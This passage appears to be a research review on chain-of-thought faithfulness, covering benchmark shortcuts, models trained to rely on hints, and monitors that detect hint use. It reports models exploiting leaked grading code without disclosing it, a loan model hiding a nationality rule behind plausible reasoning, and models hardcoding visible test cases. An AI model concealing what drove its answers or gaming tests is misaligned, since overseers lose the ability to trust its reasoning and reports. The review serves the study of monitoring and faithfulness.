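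Even a judge with the right definition may overlook missing steps. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step and removed 70% of the steps from the middle portion. Three language models still rated the solutions' completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average. The models were much better at noticing false steps. One, o4-mini, flagged 92.0% of planted errors and only 10.4% of sound steps. Such judges might accept a nearly empty chain of reasoning even though they would penalise a long one for a single mistake. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a similar weakness outside mathematics, where a judge gave top faithfulness scores to some interpretations that merely echoed the original text and that human raters considered weak.

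A more demanding test is to remove the chain's conclusion and give the rest to another model. When Zhong and colleagues did this with chains from the model trained on OpenToM, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. A chain that contained only a conclusion would not have helped. This test measures whether a chain is useful, but other measures of faithfulness are needed to show that the model that produced the chain relied on it.

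### Causal questions from a generator

CLadder, released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question begins with a causal graph, which shows how variables influence one another, and a query about it. A program computes the answer, and a template turns the graph and query into ordinary language. The questions cover correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened under different circumstances.

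Many researchers have treated high scores on CLadder as evidence of causal reasoning. To test this, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and chose four open models that had probably not seen CLadder. The models' zero-shot accuracy ranged from 52.1% to 63.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

Clarke and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on public CLadder questions using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves an existing weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose scaled product supplies the adjustment:

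W′ = W + (α / r) BA

Here r, the width of the small matrices, was 16 in this experiment, and α sets the scale. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

All four models exceeded 80% accuracy after 2,000 training examples and 94% after 16,000. The zero-shot scores show that training caused a large gain, but they don't show what the models learned.

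They could have learned a great deal from surface patterns. Many CLadder questions about an average treatment effect give two probabilities,

P(X = 1 | Y = 0) = p₁ and P(X = 1 | Y = 1) = p₂

and ask whether setting Y to 1 would make X more likely. Comparing p₁ with p₂, and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, gives the right answer almost every time. In general this comparison can mislead, because a third factor Z may influence both X and Y. When Z accounts for all such influence, the proper calculation averages over its values:

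P(X = 1 | do(Y = 1)) = Σ_z P(X = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Some CLadder questions include up to seven probabilities, but the first two are nearly always enough to answer them. Questions about collider bias are even easier, because the answer is always "no" if the question asks whether X affects Y and "yes" if it asks whether X does not affect Y.

### Reasoning or surface patterns

To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included the first, second and last probabilities in a question, the question's length, and the presence of words such as "increase". It could not work through a causal graph, but it correctly answered 87% of questions held out from its training.

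An earlier audit had missed this. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the answers in 19 benchmarks from word counts, word pairs and measures of readability. According to Clarke and colleagues, that audit rated CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. But word counts can't represent whether one probability is larger than another. The datasets that passed Zhong and colleagues' audit could similarly contain patterns that nobody has tested for.

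The fine-tuned models did better than the random forest, but that isn't proof of reasoning, because a language model can learn many more patterns than the forest's inputs allow. All four models improved at about the same rate, although the largest has roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign of superficial learning, but it is weak evidence, since models of different sizes could also learn a simple correct method equally fast.

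Their next tests used commercial models, several of which scored above 90% on CLadder when allowed to reason before answering. Removing the background and causal graph from the questions lowered the accuracy of five such models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, but some questions can be answered without the graph, including those that ask only for an overall probability. Removing the probabilities needed to calculate the answer gave more convincing evidence of shortcuts, because accuracy remained 11 to 21 points above chance. The collider questions don't require those numbers, but they make up only 4% of the test and could account for about two points. Most of the above-chance accuracy must have come from elsewhere, such as the story, which often predicts the answer in CLadder.

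Clarke and colleagues also deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When they removed "hard" from "hard-working" in one question, GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 attempts fell from 100% to about zero. On a nearly identical question about other variables, its accuracy was 8% before any deletion. A model that reliably calculated causal effects wouldn't show these differences, but one that did the arithmetic unreliably might, so the result isn't specific evidence of a learned shortcut.

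Finally, they tested the models on CounterBench, a separate benchmark with similar questions:

| Model | CLadder, zero-shot | CounterBench, zero-shot | CounterBench after 4,000 CLadder examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.1% | 50.5% | 59.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 55.3% | 50.4% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% | 50.8% | 68.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 63.9% | 50.4% | 71.5% |

Fine-tuning on CLadder raised the models' CounterBench scores by 9 to 21 points, but the random forest scored 79.1%, higher than any of them. The two benchmarks evidently share surface patterns, so the models could have improved by learning those patterns rather than a general ability to reason causally.

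The commercial models all scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, which is about chance. Clarke and colleagues argue that these models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data. But if they had learned the same patterns as the fine-tuned models, they should have beaten chance on CounterBench too, and Clarke and colleagues accept that they seem to rely on something else. Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.5's CLadder score from 81.4% to 94.7%, which fits real calculation at least as well as pattern matching. The evidence for learned surface patterns is therefore stronger for the fine-tuned models, whose scores before exposure are known, than for the commercial ones.

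### Why new questions keep the old patterns

Generating new questions mostly prevents models from succeeding by memory, but CLadder can produce only a limited number of questions of some types, so the public training data may have included some of the test questions. For three of the ten types, Clarke and colleagues' test set contains every question the generator could produce. These questions make up 15% of the test. A model that remembered all of them and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so memorised answers can't explain scores above 94%.

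The patterns remain because they come from the generator, not from any particular set of questions. If s is a surface feature, such as which probability is larger, and a is the answer, the best a model can do using s alone is

accuracy = Σ_s P(s) × max_a P(a | s)

Both probabilities depend on how the generator chooses its numbers, stories and wording. Generating more questions doesn't change them, so a rule learned from old questions works equally well on new ones. A larger training set only makes the rule easier to learn.

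Choosing difficult questions doesn't solve the problem either. ExploreToM searches for stories that an existing model gets wrong, but that model hasn't been trained on ExploreToM. A model trained on enough of these stories can learn that the last container is usually the answer, even if the stories were hard for it before.

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping both the generator and its output private. Failing that, they recommend comparing language models with a simpler model trained on the public questions. On CLadder, the baseline would then be 87% instead of 50%.

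The invented letter puzzle has a similar flaw. Its intact and broken prompts both end with the rule that a leads to d, so the answer is always the last letter. A model trained on thousands of these puzzles could learn to give the last letter and then succeed on every broken prompt without using the direct rule. The prompts with no route would reveal this shortcut, because the model would answer d there too, but changing the letters would not. Shuffling the order of the rules during training would remove the pattern.

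## Models trained until they depend on a hint

A benchmark can teach a model a shortcut by accident, but some researchers teach one deliberately. They usually want to test whether a model's use of a hint is visible in its chain of thought or internal states. This requires many answers that depend on the hint. An ordinary model may not produce enough of them, because it might ignore the hint or solve the question without it.

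Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show how much this matters. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer at a rate p₀ without the hint and at a higher rate p₁ with it. At least a share R of its hinted answers then came from the hint:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose also that a monitor, meaning a program that looks for signs of hint use, flags a share T of all the hinted answers. Its detection rate r on the answers that the hint caused has these limits:

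max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, T / R)

If a hint makes a model give the hinted answer 50% of the time instead of 40%, then R, the share of those answers caused by the hint, is 0.2. A monitor that flags half of the hinted answers could be catching all of the hint-caused ones or none of them. Training the model until it always gives the hinted answer raises R to 0.6. A monitor that flags half of the answers then catches between 17% and 83% of the hint-caused ones. That range is still wide, but it rules out a monitor that catches all or none of them.

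### The total effect of a hint

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) examined whether hint use becomes harder to detect when a model reasons in hidden states instead of words. It compared four specialised versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One wrote out its steps, one answered directly, and the other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, fed hidden states back into the model, much as COCONUT does. The questions came from GSM8K and from ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options. In the hint, the user suggested an answer and asked what the model thought.

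Ferreira and colleagues measure reliance on the hint by its total effect:

TE = P(hinted answer | hint present) − P(hinted answer | hint absent)

In the main tests the hint was always the correct answer, so both probabilities are accuracies. The starting model answered 37.2% of GSM8K questions correctly without the hint and 45.9% with it, a total effect of 8.7 points. On ECQA its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 58.4%, a total effect of 18.6 points.

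The hints were correct because wrong hints would have made the monitor's job trivial. A model rarely arrives at a particular wrong number by itself, so anyone who saw its answer match a wrong hint would know where the answer came from. With a correct hint, the monitor has to work out whether the model took the answer from the user or would have given it anyway.

These are the total effects for the four specialised versions, in percentage points, before and after training on hints:

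| Version | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | ECQA, before | ECQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.0 | 74.3 | 6.7 | 28.7 |
| Written chain | −3.2 | 39.1 | 23.5 | 32.3 |
| CODI | −24.8 | 40.1 | 1.0 | 30.5 |
| SIM-CoT | −26.6 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 35.4 |

Putting the correct answer in the prompt lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5% to 30.7%, probably because CODI had trained on bare mathematics problems and an extra sentence with an extra number in it interfered with its calculation. The large negative values don't mean that the models resisted the hint, because a model that ignored it would have a total effect of about zero.

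The "before" columns serve as a trained control because these versions had already been trained on the task without hints. On ECQA, that training lowered CODI's total effect from the starting model's 18.6 points to 1.0, and the hint training then raised it to 30.5. Comparing only the first and last figures would attribute 11.9 points to the hint training instead of 29.5. Part of the initial drop occurred because training without hints raised CODI's accuracy without the hint to 66.4%, which left fewer wrong answers for a hint to correct.

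### Comparing models at equal reliance

Without further training, the models would have followed the hint to very different degrees, or not at all, so Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned every version on a mixture of prompts with and without hints before comparing monitors on them. For GSM8K, 80% of the examples included the correct answer as a hint and 20% had no hint. For ECQA, 70% had no hint, 20% to 27% had a correct hint and the rest had a wrong one. The examples without hints were meant to preserve the models' ordinary skill, and accuracy without a hint never fell by more than 2.4 points.

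The researchers measured the total effect every five training steps on about 500 validation questions. They saved a copy of the model whenever the effect had risen by more than three points since the last save. They repeated each run with three random seeds, and a run typically produced six to ten copies. This gave them a series of models for each way of reasoning, ranging from slight to nearly complete reliance on the hint, so they could compare a written-chain model with a hidden-state model that had about the same total effect.

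Because the models are matched on how often they follow the hint, a difference in that rate can't explain why a monitor would do better on one kind of model. Using several seeds also makes it less likely that a result depends on one lucky training run.

Two models with the same total effect can still rely on the hint to different degrees, because the total effect can't exceed the share of questions a model gets wrong without the hint. On GSM8K, the written-chain model gets about 40% of questions wrong without it, so a total effect of 39 points means the model takes the hint on almost every question it would otherwise miss. The direct-answer model gets about 75% wrong, so the same total effect means it takes the hint on only about half of the questions it would otherwise miss.

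Matching also can't show how a model uses hints when nobody trained it to. Ferreira and colleagues call the reliance "induced". On GSM8K, when the hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last step of the written chain 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. In one case, the chain ended by calculating 80 and the model answered 60. A monitor that reads the chain can easily catch this contradiction. But a short round of fine-tuning may have taught the model to copy the hinted number at the end without changing its arithmetic. A model that follows hints without such training might instead adjust its steps until they lead to the hinted answer.

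ECQA offered a chance to check, because the written-chain model already had a total effect of 23.5 points there before it trained on hints. Running the monitors on that version would have shown whether the two kinds of reliance look alike, but Ferreira and colleagues report results only for the hint-trained copies. In those copies, the chain failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of the hint-caused answers and 7% of the others. The chain was accordingly much less useful to a monitor than on GSM8K. When the researchers replaced the chains behind hint-caused answers with chains from other questions, which forced a mismatch, the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. (AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a random hint-caused answer a higher score than a random answer of the other kind, so 0.5 is guessing.)

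The most consistent monitor was a small classifier, or probe, that read the model's internal activations at the answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that detection depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in words. Their evidence supports this well for one small model and one type of hint. Even changing the questions could make the monitors worse. The SIM-CoT probe's AUROC fell by 0.25, to 0.53, when the questions came from another common-sense dataset. On a new set of mathematics problems, most monitors got only slightly worse.

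### Rewarding Claude for hinted wrong answers

Anthropic had already trained a model to depend on hints in 2025, in a follow-up to the experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints only about 25% of the time. In each training environment, the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a fragment of grading code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for choosing that answer. Claude learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the environments, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. Often the reasoning contained an argument for the wrong answer instead. In one example, it switched abruptly from the correct option to the hinted one with no justification.

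Using wrong hints strengthens this design because Claude would rarely have chosen those options without them. Nearly all of the hinted answers must therefore have come from the hint, which makes the upper and lower limits of Fu and colleagues almost equal. The 2% figure is therefore close to the true rate of disclosure in those environments.

The drop from 25% to under 2% is a poor measure of what the training did. The 25% is an average over several types of hint, some of them correct, and it counts only questions where Claude used the hint. After training, Claude used the hint on almost every question, so the second figure covers nearly all of them. A proper zero-shot control, which the published account doesn't include, would run the original Claude in the same environments and record how often it admitted using the hint when it had used it. Claude may have rarely mentioned leaked grading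 code even before training rewarded it for following that code.

### A loan officer that can skip its reasoning

The hint can also be an ordinary detail in the prompt that determines the model's answer only after training. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt told the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, but the main reward was for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model also received smaller rewards for laying out its reasoning and giving a valid recommendation.

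After training, the model followed the nationality rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, yet nationality never appeared as a reason in its chains of thought. It was mentioned in 43.9% of responses, almost the same as the 42.8% before training, and usually only where the model restated the application. However, the reasoning changed with nationality. For two otherwise identical applications, the model treated a $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and as a sign of high risk for the American.

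*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), a forum post, reports that the trained model still followed the rule on 73.6% of applications when Arditi made it give its recommendation without writing any reasoning first. The figure rose to 81.3% when Arditi also removed the request for reasoning from the prompt. The post argues that much of the written reasoning is left over from training, because reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a rewarded response, including sentences that had no part in producing the answer.

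The post concludes that the model can do the work internally most of the time, which is somewhat generous. Half of the applicants were Canadian, so flipping a coin would match the rule 50% of the time. If the model knew the right recommendation for a share k of the applications and guessed the rest, then

match rate = k + (1 − k) / 2

This makes k about 47% with the original prompt and 63% with the altered one. So roughly half to two thirds of the learned rule remained without the chain.

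Another test by Arditi and colleagues seems to point the other way. They took 1,200 responses whose chains didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and kept the original chain. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the chain even when the application now called for the opposite answer.

The results are compatible if nationality can affect the answer in two ways. Normally, it biases the chain of thought, which in turn biases the recommendation. Without a chain of thought, nationality affects the answer directly, though less reliably. The written reasoning can then influence the answer without showing what the answer was based on.

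Readers of both posts questioned whether these tests took the model too far from its training. One pointed out that the model had never seen a chain that disagreed with the application, so its behaviour in the swap test might be a reaction to an unnatural prompt. This reader thought the model could have chosen its answer before writing anything and used the chain to store it. Arditi then let the model add to the old chain, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. When Arditi deleted the second half of the chain and let the model write the rest, the model often wrote its way back to the rule, and the share fell to about 37%.

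The removal test has a similar weakness, because the model had always written a chain in training. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format. The 7.7-point gain from changing the prompt supports this, but it doesn't rule out that the model partly relies on the chain. Briefly training the model to answer without a chain, on applications that leave out nationality, would help separate the two explanations.

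A commenter on that post suggested that Anthropic's examples of useless reasoning arose because the model was outside its training distribution. The person who replied questioned this because Claude seemed to have been trained and tested in the same environment, with the leaked hint in its prompt. Both could be right about different experiments. The figures of 99% and 2% come from the environments that rewarded Claude for following hints. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, then tested it in a new setting, multiple-choice questions with hints. The 2% figure applies to Claude in the setting where it learned to follow hints, and Claude might treat another kind of hint quite differently.

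### Confidence that arrives too early

Even if the chain doesn't mention the hint, the timing of the model's decision may reveal that the model used it. A model that works out an answer should become confident in it only as the steps accumulate, whereas one that copied a hint can be confident from the start. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found direct support for this in *Catching rationalization in the act*, where probes applied to a model's activations before it began its chain predicted hint-driven answers as well as a monitor that read the whole chain.

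Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built a detector that doesn't need a trained probe. It works as follows:

1. After each step of the chain, the tester stops the model and makes it begin its final answer.
2. The tester records the probabilities the model gives to every possible first token of that answer and calculates how concentrated they are.
3. The tester plots this confidence against progress through the chain and takes the area under the curve. A large area means that the model was confident early, which suggests a shortcut.

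The measure of confidence is negative entropy:

C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, C is −1.39. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, C is −0.17, much closer to the maximum of zero. Computing C doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which is an advantage over the earlier detector in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). That detector also cuts the chain short, but it measures how often the forced answers earn the reward.

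Wang and colleagues use the model from before reinforcement learning as a control. They flag a response if it reaches the reward with less reasoning than that model needed on average. This assumes that the original model wasn't already using the hints. Models often follow cues without such training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their detector less sensitive.

Zhang and colleagues tested their detector on three small models in three settings. These are the results for mathematics:

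| Shortcut | Trained on the shortcut? | AUROC across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| A remark that a Stanford professor favours the correct answer | No | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| The correct answer disguised as the question's number | Yes | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| A grader that also accepts any multiple of 5 | Yes | 0.90 to 0.95 |

The detector did better on models that had trained on the shortcut. The shortcuts also differ, so the table alone doesn't show that training caused the better detection. But when Zhang and colleagues tested copies of models saved during training on disguised answers, detection was harder early on, when a model had only begun to exploit the answers, and improved as the model came to rely on them. Scores from fully dependent models may therefore overstate how well the detector would work on a model that uses a hint only occasionally.

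### Answers that the removal rule misses

To score a detector, Zhang and colleagues first need to know which answers were shortcuts. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes while the hint or loophole is present and fails once they remove it. They remove a hint by running the model again without it, and a faulty grader by grading the same answer again properly.

The rule works when the model can't solve the question. It goes wrong when the model could have solved the question but copied the hint anyway, because the answer is still correct after the hint is gone:

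| What the model does when it sees a hint | Correct hint | No hint | Wrong hint | Verdict of the removal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it, and couldn't solve the question | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Shortcut |
| Copies it, but could solve the question | Right | Right | Wrong | Not a shortcut |
| Ignores it and solves the question | Right | Right | Right | Not a shortcut |

Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 questions without the hint but copies the hint on all 100. It scores 100 with the hint and 40 without, so the rule detects 60 shortcuts and misses 40. When the hint is correct, the total effect misses the same 40 and would be 60 points. Ferreira and colleagues' direct-answer model scored 99.6% on GSM8K with the hint and 25.3% without it. It may well have copied the hint on nearly every question, including those it could answer, but its total effect could not have exceeded 74.7 points.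 Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out cases where a hint influences the reasoning without changing the outcome.

This also distorts the detector's score. If the model is confident from the start on the 40 missed questions because it copied the hint, the detector should flag them, but the removal rule counts each flag as a false alarm. Some of those questions may be so easy that the model would have been confident early without the hint, and flagging those would be a real false alarm. The rule can't separate the two cases.

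Wang and colleagues used a stricter test for hints in the prompt, replacing the correct hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model failed. As the table shows, this catches a model that copies a hint it doesn't need. It can still miss a model that compares the hint with its own rough work and uses it only if it looks plausible. Such a model might skip several steps when the hint is right and reject the hint when it is wrong.

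The removal rule can also mislead in the opposite direction, particularly after training. One of Zhang and colleagues' models had learned to find the answer in the question's number. When they asked it how many of 93 students took only a mathematics class, it correctly answered 39 with the hint. Without the hint, it again worked out 39, but then said that 28 would fit better "based on typical problem constraints and options" and gave that as its answer, although the question had no options. Under the rule, the original answer counts as a shortcut because the model failed without the hint. The model may have depended on being given an answer, but it could clearly do the calculation. Removing the hint had put it in a situation its training had not covered.

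Chance can also make a model appear to use a shortcut, because a model that ignored the hint may still fail on its second attempt. Ferreira and colleagues reduced this problem by always taking the model's most likely next token. With random sampling, the tester needs repeated attempts, and Fu and colleagues show that even then, separate runs generally can't identify which answers the hint caused.

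In the letter puzzle, the removal rule would mean deleting the direct rule, "a leads to d", from an intact prompt. A model that can follow the links would still answer d, even if it had been using the direct rule before the deletion. The stricter test would change the direct rule to "a leads to e" and keep the links to d. An answer of e would show that the model had followed the direct rule. However, the changed prompt would contradict itself, and a model might handle a contradiction differently from a shortcut that agrees with the chain.

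## Training for faithful reasoning, then testing on unfamiliar hints

Researchers can also train models to disclose hints rather than rely on them. Suppose a model trains on questions that come with a professor's opinion, and every sample answer admits to following it. The model may learn to report whatever influenced its answer, or it may learn only to mention professors. Either way, it would look faithful on new questions with a professor's opinion, but if it had learned only to mention professors, it might not admit to using a leaked answer key.

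Zaman and Srivastava raised this concern in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) about verbalization fine-tuning, which trains models to admit when they exploit a flaw in their reward. They think it is unclear how well the method generalises, because its held-out tests closely match its training data. Two methods from 2026 were tested on less familiar hints.

### Three properties of a faithful chain

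Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask how information gets from the prompt P to the answer A. In faithful reasoning it passes through the written chain C, and in unfaithful reasoning some of it goes straight from the prompt to the answer. They require three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain contains enough to determine the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
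- **Completeness:** for someone who has the chain, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

To measure sufficiency, a separate model reads the chain and predicts the answer, and the researchers calculate the entropy of its prediction. For the other two properties, they calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token would affect the model's answer. If g is that sensitivity, then

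direct effect = Σ g over the prompt / Σ g over all tokens

necessity = Σ g over the chain / Σ g over all tokens

If the sensitivities add up to 30 for the prompt, 60 for the chain and 10 for the answer's own tokens, the direct effect is 0.3 and the necessity is 0.6. A faithful chain should have a low direct effect and a high necessity. One weakness is that a longer chain can get a larger share just by having more tokens.

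Jia and colleagues also tried blocking the model's access to the prompt or the chain and measuring how far the answer probabilities moved:

completeness: D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity: D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

A check of the measures compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures also rated Qwen as more faithful, but the blocking measure of necessity rated DeepSeek higher. This is a modest check, since a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time.

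A chain can have all three properties and still omit a hint that the model used. Suppose the right answer is 80 and the prompt suggests 60. The model might invent a deduction of 20, conclude that the answer is 60, and never mention the suggestion. The chain determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the chain's last line would change the answer. Testers therefore also have to check whether the chain mentions the hint, as Jia and colleagues did.

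### Training answers to depend on the chain

Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result. They left the model's attempts and rewards alone and changed how the model learned from them, in four ways:

- The **update mask** stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the computer calculates the change to the weights.
- The **gradient mask** leaves that calculation's inputs alone but stops learning from strengthening the direct connections between prompt and answer.
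- **CoT Gradient** lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- **FACT**, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

CoT Gradient replaces each layer's usual calculation, Y = XW + b, with

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) fixed(W) + b

where m is 1 for tokens in the chain and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and "fixed" means that learning treats those weights as constants. The output Y is the same as before, but the weights W learn only from the chain.

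In the first experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess. The guess was correct 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy levelled off near 75%, and the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four changes made the model mention the guesses much more often. CoT Gradient also clearly raised accuracy on problems with wrong guesses.

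The researchers counted a mention whenever the chain contained the guessed number. This is a loose criterion, because a correct guess is the same number as the answer, so a chain that simply works out the answer can count as a mention. A further test is more convincing. They altered the guess either in the prompt or in the chain and compared how far each edit moved the answer probabilities:

(chain effect − prompt effect) / (chain effect + prompt effect)

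Under ordinary training, this measure fell further and further below zero, meaning the prompt had more influence than the chain of thought. It stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks, while FACT improved it less consistently.

In the second experiment, larger Gemma models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. The models learned to cheat by writing the visible test inputs and their expected outputs into the programs as a list. With every training method, the 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the list almost never appeared in the chain of thought. It appeared there much more often after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, but not with the gradient mask. The practical benefit is small in this task because anyone who reads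 the finished program can see the list.

### Wrong hints that appear only at evaluation

These models had been trained on the same hints or tests that the researchers used to judge them. For a less familiar test, Jia and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of mathematics problems, without hints. They used ordinary reinforcement learning for one copy and CoT Gradient for the other. They then tested both copies on 1,000 other problems with wrong numerical hints added.

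Both copies solved the problems equally well without hints and followed the wrong hints at similar rates. With ordinary training, responses that followed a hint became less likely to mention it as training went on. With CoT Gradient, explicit mentions stayed stable, and implicit ones levelled off at around 90% of the responses that followed a hint.

The ordinarily trained copy is a good trained control because it practised on the same problems for the same reward. The model at the start of training is the untrained control. Explicit disclosure of hints was stable under CoT Gradient, so the method mainly preserved disclosure that ordinary training reduced. Comparing only the two trained copies would make it look as if CoT Gradient had taught the model to disclose hints.

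The 90% figure is weaker evidence. If an implicit mention again means that the chain contains the hinted number, any chain that ends by stating a copied answer counts as one, even if it doesn't indicate where the number came from.

Since neither copy was trained on hints, the difference between them can't come from phrases about professors learned in training. This is better evidence of a general habit than the arithmetic result is. But it comes from one model, and only CoT Gradient was tested this way. The result also leaves open whether a model trained to disclose one kind of hint would disclose another.

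### Resisting a hint and disclosing it

A model resists a hint if its answer doesn't follow it, and discloses a hint if its chain admits to following it. Suppose a share f of all responses follow a wrong hint, and a share d of those disclose it. Then

silent following = f × (1 − d)

If f is 50% and d is 20%, the model silently follows the hint in 40% of responses. Halving f or raising d to 60% would reduce this to 20%. Only the first change makes the answers more accurate. The second helps people reading the chains catch mistakes, and is also useful when the hint is correct. A model that resists every hint would also ignore good advice, as happened in Gupta and colleagues' consistency training.

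Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, increased disclosure without training the model at all. They compared a model's internal activations on responses that mentioned a hint with those on responses that didn't, then added the average difference to the model's activations as it wrote. The hints all pointed to wrong options. These are the results for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, with a professor's opinion as the hint:

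| Measure | Before | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that chose the hinted option | 32% | 35% |
| Responses that mentioned the hint | 62% | 89% |
| Share of hinted choices that didn't mention it | 31% | 5% |

Silent following fell from about 10% of responses (0.32 × 0.31) to about 2%, although the model chose the hinted option slightly more often. The method also worked with unfamiliar hints. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, an adjustment built from one kind of hint raised mentions of a second kind about as much as an adjustment built for the second kind did. But the average increase on GPQA was only about 7 points, and the method worked reliably only in the largest of three models.

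A mention of the hint is useful to a monitor only if it helps show which answers depended on the hint. Based on the figures in the table, the mention rate also rose among responses that did not choose the hinted option, from about 59% to 86%. Some of those responses may have explained why the hint was wrong, which would be honest. But a monitor that treated every mention as an admission of relying on the hint would now raise more false alarms.

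### Rewarding chains that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain for helping someone else predict what the model would do without the hint. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue in the prompt, then answers it again without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the chain and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
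3. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the original model rewrites the chain, trying up to ten times to make the prediction come out right.
4. The model trains towards the faithful chains and away from the unfaithful ones, with extra weight on chains that helped or misled the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone.

One physics question asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. The prompt marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model's chain of thought just called that option correct. After training, the model still chose it, but its chain of thought worked out that the pull would double, noted that the marked answer seemed physically wrong, and gave the mark as the reason for choosing it. The simulator could now predict that the model would answer "twice as much" without the mark.

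Hase and Potts score the simulator as a monitor for cue use with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the monitor catches. Suppose a cue changes 16 answers out of 100. A monitor that never flags anything is right 84% of the time, but its recall and G-mean are both zero. If it catches 12 of the 16 and wrongly flags 21 of the other 84, it classifies 75% of each group correctly, so its G-mean is 75%. On the steered Gemma model, the G-mean would fall from about 53% to 37% for a monitor that simply counted mentions, because the extra false alarms outweigh the extra catches.

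The researchers trained on six cues and kept six others for testing. The training cues were a comment or tick beside an option, two versions of a fake answer key, and two endorsements by named professors. The test cues included a claim that the model had given the answer before, a memory from school, a plea from someone who might lose their job, and a message from a ouija board. On the unfamiliar cues, the G-mean rose from 35% to 70% for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 35% to 61% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

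In another experiment, gpt-oss-20b trained on MMLU questions with cues and then faced three other datasets:

| Dataset | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (new questions) | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| ARC (school science) | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 24.7% | 71.8% |

Hase and Potts tested whether the untrained models scored poorly because nobody had told them what the monitor needed. They described the test in the large Qwen model's prompt, which raised its G-mean on MMLU by 11.1 points, while training raised it by 35.9 points. Unclear instructions therefore explain at most about a third of the gain, unless a better description would have helped more.

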